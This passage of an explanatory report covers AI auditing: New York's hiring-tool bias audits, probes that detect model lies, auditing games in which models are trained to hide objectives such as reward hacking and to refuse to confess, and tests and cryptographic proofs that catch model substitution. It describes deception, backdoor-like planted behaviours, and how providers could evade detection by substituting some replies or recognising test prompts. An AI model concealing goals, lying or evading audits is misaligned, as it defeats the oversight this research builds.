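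A bigger problem is that 83 percent of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. The city's example leaves out 250 such people. The impact ratio it gives for Black applicants as a whole is 0.84, based on 170 selected out of 390. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest possible ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate would be 170/640 and the ratio 0.51. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

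Both extremes are very unlikely, but the calculation shows that the reported figure may mean little when many people are missing. In the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption. That share was 28 percent when the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

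If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use "test data", but the city has not specified what that data should look like. About one in six of the audit reports used test data. One auditor gave imaginary applicants random numbers as scores. Random scores nearly always produce ratios close to 1 when the groups are large, so such an audit provides no evidence about the real tool.

### Enforcement

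The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was in charge of enforcement, relied mainly on complaints from the public. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the period.

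Applicants found it hard to complain. A rejected candidate rarely knows whether software or a person turned her down, and the law depends on her noticing that an audit is missing from a website.

The department had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data, and whether the results were properly posted.

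The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, get technical help in reviewing audits, and monitor whether employers repeat the audits every year. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, saying that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since the department had hardly looked for violations. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become stricter, but they work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

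The department has since gained more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the fall, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill introduced in May would create an office for AI complaints within the department, although the office could only recommend penalties.

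Stricter enforcement would probably increase the number of audits but not their quality. The law allows pooled data, the median cutoff and loosely defined test data, so an employer can comply fully and still publish ratios that give readers little information about its own hiring.

A low ratio may also have fewer consequences than it used to. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), by Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, describes the Trump administration's attack on disparate-impact law, which forbids practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. The four-fifths rule helps identify such practices. Applicants can still sue, and the city has its own human rights law, but an employer that publishes a low ratio now has less reason to expect a federal investigation.

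The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly people screen them instead, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

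### What a test can miss

A test measures a system's performance only on the cases it includes. Diakopoulos notes that when real people donate data about what an online feed showed them, it is better evidence than data from simulated users. Real people do things a tester wouldn't think of, such as making spelling mistakes, leaving out important facts and changing the subject halfway through. A chatbot that does well on 3,000 tidy questions may do worse with real users. The margin of error does not cover this difference, because it allows only for chance in drawing the sample.

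The system may also change after the test. Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, during which the seller can update the tool many times. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 pairs of audit reports from 2023 and 2024, but the reports lacked version numbers, so they often couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from the tool or from the applicants. Users of an online service usually can't check that it still runs the model that the assessor tested. A system may even behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

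Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a good sample and a stable model. A maximum failure rate of 0.1 percent may be fine for a tool that suggests restaurants, but not for one that answers questions about drug doses. To establish a lower maximum, the assessor needs more data, more computing power or access to the model's internals.

A test can also use a criterion that has little to do with the harm. The impact ratio, for example, does not measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose candidates by coin toss would have a ratio close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

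*Applied and Filtered* (2026) gives a real example from Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people who registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, which is not a significant difference. An audit that stopped there, as one under Local Law 144 might, would find no bias. But when the researchers followed people through each stage of hiring, they found five disparities. The impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The overall figures were correct, but they measured only who got a job, not which job or at what salary.

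Some harms do not show up in an audit of any single employer. Among people who applied for ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the share would have been lower if the ten decisions had been independent. Each rejection may be reasonable on its own, but the applicant has in effect had fewer than ten chances, because similar models scored the same games each time. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

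### Tests that need nobody's permission

Many of the problems with Local Law 144 arise because employers and sellers supply the data and decide whether to publish. An assessor who sends in her own cases depends on them much less. Kline and colleagues, whose data Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed, sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which ones led to a callback. They varied the applicants' names and other personal details but kept the résumés otherwise equally appealing. Applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in about 7 percent of the positions.

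Testing a tool with applications written by the tester gives better evidence of discrimination than an impact ratio. A low ratio may mean that the tool treats two groups differently, or that the applicants in those groups had different qualifications. A tester who writes the applications can rule out a difference in qualifications. She also knows the race and sex she gave each applicant, so none of that data is missing.

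The same approach works for a public chatbot. Anyone can give it the same loan application a few thousand times, under a man's name and under a woman's name, and compare the advice. Another person can repeat the test to check the result, or run it monthly to see whether an update has changed anything. A regulator can run it without warning, which gives the company less chance to prepare. Companies can make testing harder by blocking accounts or forbidding tests in their terms of use. The approach also doesn't work for systems that outsiders can't query, such as nH Predict.

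Outside tests also measure what people encounter when they use a system. A lender might test its model thoroughly and then connect it to a form that mixes up two fields, so the decisions are wrong even though the model works. A tester who applies through the form can catch this error, which examining the model alone would miss. But the tester sees only the combined result. Kline and colleagues could show that some employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names, but not whether a recruiter, software or both had rejected them.

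## What an auditor gains from seeing inside the model

An outside tester can show that a lender's model treats women worse than men with the same finances, but not what inside the model causes the difference. An auditor who can see the internals may find the cause, as well as problems that the tests missed. How much this access helps depends on what the auditor is looking for, and developers are reluctant to grant it.

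### Activations and probes

A network's activations are the values it computes on the way to an output. They change with every input, while the network's weights stay the same. The 100-unit network that predicted arrests computes 100 activations for each person, one from each unit. A large language model computes thousands in every layer for every token.

Nobody can make sense of such a list by reading it, so auditors train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from another model's activations. To build a probe that detects lies, an auditor would:

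1. Collect replies from the model and label each one honest or a lie.
2. Run the model on each reply and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit the probe so that lies get high scores and honest replies get low ones.
4. Test it on replies that it has not seen.

The simplest kind of probe is a weighted sum,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the h's are activations and training sets the w's and b. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 9, 6 and 3, and three honest replies score 5, 2 and 1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

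An accurate probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. If a loan application includes the applicant's first name, a probe can probably predict the applicant's sex from the activations, even if sex has no effect on the decision.

To find out what the model uses, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes. Superposition makes it hard to know which activations to change, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few patterns from a large collection. They look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and name it, for example "female applicant". They can then remove the pattern and rerun the model. If the loan advice changes, the model was using the pattern.

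Single units may be easier to read than researchers used to think. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work by Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92 percent of unit activations from a model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Outsiders don't know whether this holds for the leading labs' models, whose designs are secret.

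### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Testing can therefore reveal faults but cannot prove that a model has none. Random testing is almost useless for finding a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because random inputs are very unlikely to include it.

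A black-box auditor can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. She can calculate how each small change to an input would move the output, and keep making the changes that push the model toward failure. She can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running this kind of input search on a freely available model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit without the developer's permission, although an attack that works on the open model may not work on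 a closed one.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only collect answers and check them for slant. White-box access also lets her train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics.

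A probe can usually detect information from what users say, since a capable model keeps track of it, but the auditor still doesn't know whether that information affects the answers. If the probe fails to detect it, the probe may just have been too simple.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* sets out the case for black-box testing. The test results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same test works on any kind of model, and the developer risks less by allowing it. Casper and colleagues agree that such tests are useful, but their paper surveys methods and doesn't measure how much a given audit improves with more access.

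### Measuring the value of access

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho published in November 2026, does measure this. The researchers used probes as simulated auditors and varied three resources:

- Access. The auditor first gets only the model's answer, then also its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output.
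- Data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts.
- Computing power, measured by the number of weights in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, on three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Average error |
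| Detect whether the developer has substituted the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | AUROC |
| Detect whether a reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC |

For the fairness gap, data mattered more than access. With probes of at least 10,000 weights, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For a model that approves loans, those reductions would be 4 to 10 percentage points and 1 to 3 percentage points. Larger probes also helped, by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs. Auditors of hiring tools in New York would probably gain more from complete records than from seeing inside the tools.

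The second task deals with a dishonest developer. Suppose a regulator sends a lender a woman's application and asks what the lender's model decides. The model refuses her, but the lender sends back the output for a very similar applicant whom the model approves. Goyal and colleagues made the substitutions hard to spot by picking the nearest case with the opposite outcome and similar confidence.

An auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because an approval looks the same whichever applicant receives it. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details about the applicant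 that later layers lose. With access to all of these, the average AUROC was still only about 0.7, although that average includes very small probes and audits with a single query per model.

The simulated lender took all its activations from the substitute applicant. A lender that altered them to fit the original application might escape detection, though faking consistent activations across several layers is harder than changing one answer. An auditor with the weights could avoid the problem by running the model herself, if she knew the lender used those same weights.

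### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of language model replies labeled honest or dishonest. They trained the probes on answers to true-or-false questions. A reply counted as a lie if the model had an instruction to deceive, which was withheld from the probe, and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
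|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer improved scores slightly more than 30 times as many transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The gain from full access varied considerably between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model.

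These figures probably overstate how much hidden layers help a competent auditor. The probes without hidden layers received the text only as compressed counts of word fragments, so they couldn't check facts. An auditor who looked up the answers to the true-or-false questions would probably have caught most of the lies without seeing any activations. Hidden layers are more useful when the truth is hard to look up, for instance when a model misreports what it has done.

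The researchers also tried the probes on kinds of lie that they had not trained them on:

- The user states a harmful purpose, and the model falsely denies knowing the answer.
- Under similar pressure, the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
- The model claims the opposite of its usual description of itself.

With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When the lie consisted of choosing a different answer, the probes for Meta's Llama and for Mistral's model did no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47. Adding training data lowered the AUROC of the probes that used hidden layers by about 0.02 on new kinds of lie.

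Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognize the instruction to deceive. That would explain why the Llama probe did best on the false self-descriptions, where the model may also have had an instruction to lie. Buyers of a lie detector should therefore ask which kinds of lie its maker tested it on, and whether the maker trained it on the same kinds.

### Trading one resource for another

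Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can trade some of one for more of the other and do equally well. To see where this is possible, they draw level curves, each connecting the combinations of resources that produce equally good audits.

In lie detection, an auditor gets nearly the same result from 100 transcripts with activations from one hidden layer as from 3,000 transcripts without any. A developer that refuses to reveal activations could offer the larger number of transcripts instead. But if the auditor needs an AUROC of 0.98, she needs both the larger set of transcripts and the hidden layer. If she suspects the developer of substituting answers, no number of predictions will make up for not having access to the model's internals.

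Regulators tend to argue about access alone, so estimates of how far other resources, such as data, can replace it could be useful to them. But these estimates aren't ready for use in a regulation. On Mistral's model, extra data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers, but on average across the four models it could not, so a rule based on one model might be wrong for another. The contour charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test cases, whereas a real auditor gets one attempt and can't tell whether it was lucky. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

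The first two tasks are also very different from auditing a commercial system. The classifiers took five made-up inputs and had fewer than 900 weights each, while the largest probes for the fairness task had about 200,000 weights for each level of access. No auditor of a large language model will have a probe 200 times the model's size. The lie detection task used real language models, but the transcripts came from a benchmark. None of the simulated auditors had the weights or the training data, so the study does not test the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

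### Auditing games

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task well. Four teams audited the model, and the three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it.

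The result is striking, but it is a weak test of whether access helps. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only users who work at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

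| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| The auditor changes activations to push the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the model's internals, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window, so an auditor who has only a chat window has less than full black-box access. The tools outperformed chat only when a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent.

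How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points when the training against confessing was stronger. This is worrying because an auditor most needs to see inside a model that is good at hiding something.

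Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping an auditing agent. Honesty steering made models admit to misbehavior they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following it up. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked the model generic questions about puzzles. The agent found another model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it wrote the start of the model's reply with help from a second model.

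*Pando* (2026) gives one reason for such mixed results. When a model explained its behavior truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box method. When it gave no explanation or a false one, some white-box methods helped, but only if they picked out the features that affected the decision. The paper warns that an apparent benefit of seeing inside a model may come only from asking it better questions. A fair test compares white-box methods with good black-box testing because, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes, an auditor who can see activations can almost certainly also query the model.

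All these games use planted behaviors. *Would this change your answer?* cautions that a tool may find these and still miss behaviors that arise naturally. Planting a behavior takes brief training on a narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces, and a natural fault may be more spread out. The agent in *AuditBench* was also a small model. A more capable model, or a team of people, might make better use of the same tools.

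### Interpretability as a service

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Until recently, companies did it mostly as research. They now need it to investigate incidents and watch for misbehavior, partly because newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. A Google DeepMind team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

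Goodfire sells this kind of work to other organizations and uses its tools to show what is happening inside a client's model. The company names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners, and says it halved one language model's rate of false statements. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that raise an alarm while a model is cheating on a task. Probes suit monitoring because they are small enough to run on everything a model does. But Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a client should test such a probe on kinds of cheating absent from its training data.

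Goodfire has also worked with Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models' weights, training data and methods. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the model's other improvements. Activations alone would not have been enough, because they don't record which examples shaped the model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyze model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a service meant mainly for the developer gives outsiders less assurance than an audit written for them.

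The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, after struggling over the summer to understand why its models had caused security breaches. The price suggests that developers highly value help with understanding their models.

Outside assessors can work at a developer's offices without studying its models' internals. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists access to models' full written reasoning, transcripts from training and some of OpenAI's internal tests, but not to weights or activations. Transluce wants to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior, and the tests and transcripts may be more useful for that than the models' internals.

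Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that seeing more of the development process matters because outsiders have usually tested only the finished model. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

### Trade secrets and secure access

Developers say that access to a model's internals could expose trade secrets and private information. If the weights leaked, a competitor could copy the model, and criminals could train away its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also fear an audit may reveal poor performance or careless management, which could damage the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

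Black-box access carries some of the same risks as access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train another model to imitate it. A developer that offers an auditor more queries instead of activations therefore still reveals information about its model.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to protect a model during an audit. One is de facto white-box access, in which the auditor works remotely and cannot copy the weights. Alternatively, the developer can give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data.

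Remote analysis needs limits because some results reveal the weights. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies its final activations by a table of weights to get a score for each possible token. An auditor who has enough pairs of activations and scores can solve for the table. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing only a summary of the activations. In the lie detection task, Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. The probes still worked well on familiar lies.

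Auditors who need more flexibility can have full access in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and OpenAI's assessors will work in a secure environment on its premises. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, can discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

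They also want a procedure for settling disputes, so that a developer can object to a particular request without refusing all access. EU law already has a similar procedure for people who ask how a company scored them, in which an authority or a court decides which trade secrets they may see. The assessors at OpenAI have no such right, so if Transluce asks for more access during its pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

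## Proofs about which model answered and how it behaves

Most people who use a language model have far less access to it than OpenAI's assessors do. They send text and get text back, and they can't tell whether the reply came from the model they chose. A company that hosts Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, could answer with the 70-billion-weight version instead. It could also use a quantized copy, in which every weight is rounded to take up fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 cuts the memory needed for 405 billion weights from about 810 gigabytes to about 405, so the company needs fewer chips and can still charge the same price.

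*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which gives this example, calls the practice model substitution. A provider may also substitute a less busy version when the requested one is overloaded. *NANOZK*, a paper on cryptographic proofs, adds that a provider could return stored replies without running any model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers the possibility that an attacker has tampered with the reply on its way to the user.

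Substitution also undermines tests and audits, which are evidence only about the weights that the assessor examined.

### Comparing samples of replies

A customer can't reliably check which model answered by sending the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the two replies. A language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so even an honest service will often give a different reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that replies from online services vary in practice even when the user sets this randomness to zero.

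She can instead compare how often the two models give each reply. Suppose she asks them both many times to name a season. The results below are invented.

| Reply | Trusted copy | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 50% | 40% |
| Spring | 30% | 30% |
| Autumn | 20% | 30% |

One common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In its simplest form,

MMD² = P(two replies from the copy match) + P(two replies from the service match) − 2 × P(one reply from each match)

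In this example, the result is 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. It would be zero if the two columns were identical. Longer replies almost never match exactly, so testers score how similar two texts are instead of checking whether they match.

To find out whether 0.02 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD² each time. With 100 replies from each source, about one random split in five would produce a gap this large. With 1,000 from each, almost none would, and she could conclude that the two models behave differently.

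*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an early study of commercial services, used a test based on MMD to check 31 combinations of provider and Llama model. In 11 of them, the replies differed from those of the weights Meta had published. This does not prove that anyone cheated, because a provider might have disclosed that it used a quantized copy, or might have adapted the model for its customers.

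*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that is harder for a provider to notice. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the service and many from the trusted copy, then ranks the service's reply among the others by how likely the copy was to write each one. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. A different model's replies tend to bunch up at certain ranks. The paper reports testing this on quantized models, further-trained models and complete replacements, and comparing it with MMD and another older test on three major public services.

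A dishonest provider can try to evade the test. It may recognize standard test questions and use the right model only for those, or it may substitute some replies at random. If it substitutes a random share q of its replies, every difference between the two columns is multiplied by q and MMD² by q², so the tester needs about 1/q² times as many replies. Catching a provider that substitutes one reply in 20 takes about 400 times as many replies as catching one that substitutes them all.

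The method also requires a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but only Anthropic has the weights of its Claude models. A customer who buys Claude through a reseller can compare the reseller's replies with those from Anthropic's own service, but she has no way to check Anthropic's service.

Some of these problems disappear if the provider also reveals a compressed form of the model's activations. The research program MATS lists a method, Activation-DiFR, that detects rounding to 4 bits almost perfectly from two output tokens.

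### How to prove a computation

Inference is the technical term for running a trained model. In provable inference, the provider sends the customer evidence that a particular set of weights produced a reply, without revealing the weights. It takes four steps:

1. Commit. The provider computes a short fingerprint from the weights and publishes it. Nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same fingerprint, so the provider can't switch models later without publishing a new one.
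2. Run. The model answers the customer's request, and the provider keeps a record of the input and output.
3. Prove. The provider reconstructs the calculations behind the reply and produces a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the committed weights.
4. Verify. The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the input and the output.

The last step would be pointless if it took as much work as running the model. It takes less because checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, known as matrices. Suppose a provider multiplies

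A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8)

where the semicolon separates the rows, and reports the result as C = (19 22; 43 51). The last number should be 50. To check the result without repeating the multiplication, pick two numbers at random, such as 2 and 3. Multiplying B by them gives 28 and 38, and multiplying A by those gives 104 and 236. If C were correct, multiplying it by 2 and 3 would give the same pair, but it gives 104 and 239. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying takes 125 billion multiplications and this check takes 75 million.

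A real system has to check a whole chain of calculations without revealing A, which contains the secret weights, to the customer. The provider therefore writes the record of the computation in a redundant code, so that one wrong number changes a large share of the entries. It fixes the record with another fingerprint before it learns which entries it must reveal. If an error changed half the entries, the chance that 128 random checks would all miss it would be 1 in 2¹²⁸. Random numbers mixed into the record keep the revealed entries from giving away the weights. In practice, the fingerprint determines which entries to reveal, so the provider can produce the proof without exchanging messages with the customer.

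Until recently, zero-knowledge checking was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described it as still thousands of times slower than running the model.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (Sun [孙], 2026) describes the technical report in detail, and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the measurements published with the code.

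| Step | Result on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Prove 24 requests together | About 223 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data center chip |
| Prove one request alone | About 58 seconds |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Verify one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one, without a GPU |

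*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Comparing this time with FlashProve's somewhat overstates FlashProve's advantage, because the earlier system, VerInf, ran on a small desktop machine. But Sun reports that VerInf's proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to verify, so much of the improvement must come from the method.

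FlashProve is faster partly because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to one of 128 specialized parts, called experts, and to one shared part, so only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any token. FlashProve has to prove only that the model picked the right expert and that the calculations it ran were correct. FlashProve also loads the weights onto the chip a segment at a time, so one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

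The headline speed of about 110 tokens a second counts mostly input tokens. The main test ran 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, and nearly all of those tokens were input. Each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, so the chip verified just 24 output tokens in that time. In another test, the researchers checked every token of the reply, which took no measurably longer and worked out to about 39 reply tokens a second.

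News reports say that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. According to Sun, the comparison was with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input all at once, and the measured ratios were about 72 for the batch of 24 and 94 at the heaviest load tested. Writing a reply one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently, so the ratio might be lower for a service that writes long replies.

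Apart from the cost, FlashProve has several limits:

- A request and its reply together can be no longer than 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most documents.
- The researchers started from a version of Maverick rounded to 4 bits and converted it to whole-number arithmetic. Differences between this arithmetic and that of ordinary serving software can affect the check.
- The test confirmed that each checked token was the model's highest-scoring choice. Chat services often pick at random among likely tokens, so a proof for them would also have to cover the random choice.
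- The provider sends the reply first and the proof afterward. By the time the customer finds out that someone tampered with the reply, she may have acted on it.
- The proof does not hide the model's design.

A customer also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and the team wrote computer-checked proofs of its main security guarantees in Lean, a language made for this purpose. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one and a slow one written in Lean, and that they agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the software that produces the proofs. The lack of verification for that software matters less to the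 customer, since a sound verifier rejects a false proof whatever software produced it, but a bug in it could leak the provider's weights.

The fingerprint doesn't identify a model by name. If a reseller committed to a cheap model and advertised its fingerprint as that of an expensive one, every proof would still pass. Someone has to connect the fingerprint to the name. The developer could publish the model's fingerprint, or an assessor could record the fingerprint of the model she tested and let customers check that the same model answers them. The proof also covers a specific input, so a provider that adds its own instructions to every prompt would have to disclose them or devise a proof that keeps them hidden.

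Anthropic presents the work as progress toward a possible tool for enforcing limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator could require a company to prove that certain chips were busy answering requests. But Sun notes that such proofs cannot rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

At least two companies, Attestable and Lagrange Labs, are working on similar systems. Attestable, a startup, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, its system handles up to 16,000 tokens and, like FlashProve, requires whole-number arithmetic for the main calculations. Attestable describes its speed measurements as early results. Lagrange Labs employs several of the researchers behind *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026).

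### Checking a random sample

A business that sent 1,000 requests a day and wanted a proof for each would have to download about 19 gigabytes and spend nearly five hours checking the proofs one after another each day. Producing them would take the provider about as much extra computing power as answering 70,000 to 95,000 requests. But checking a few requests at random is enough.

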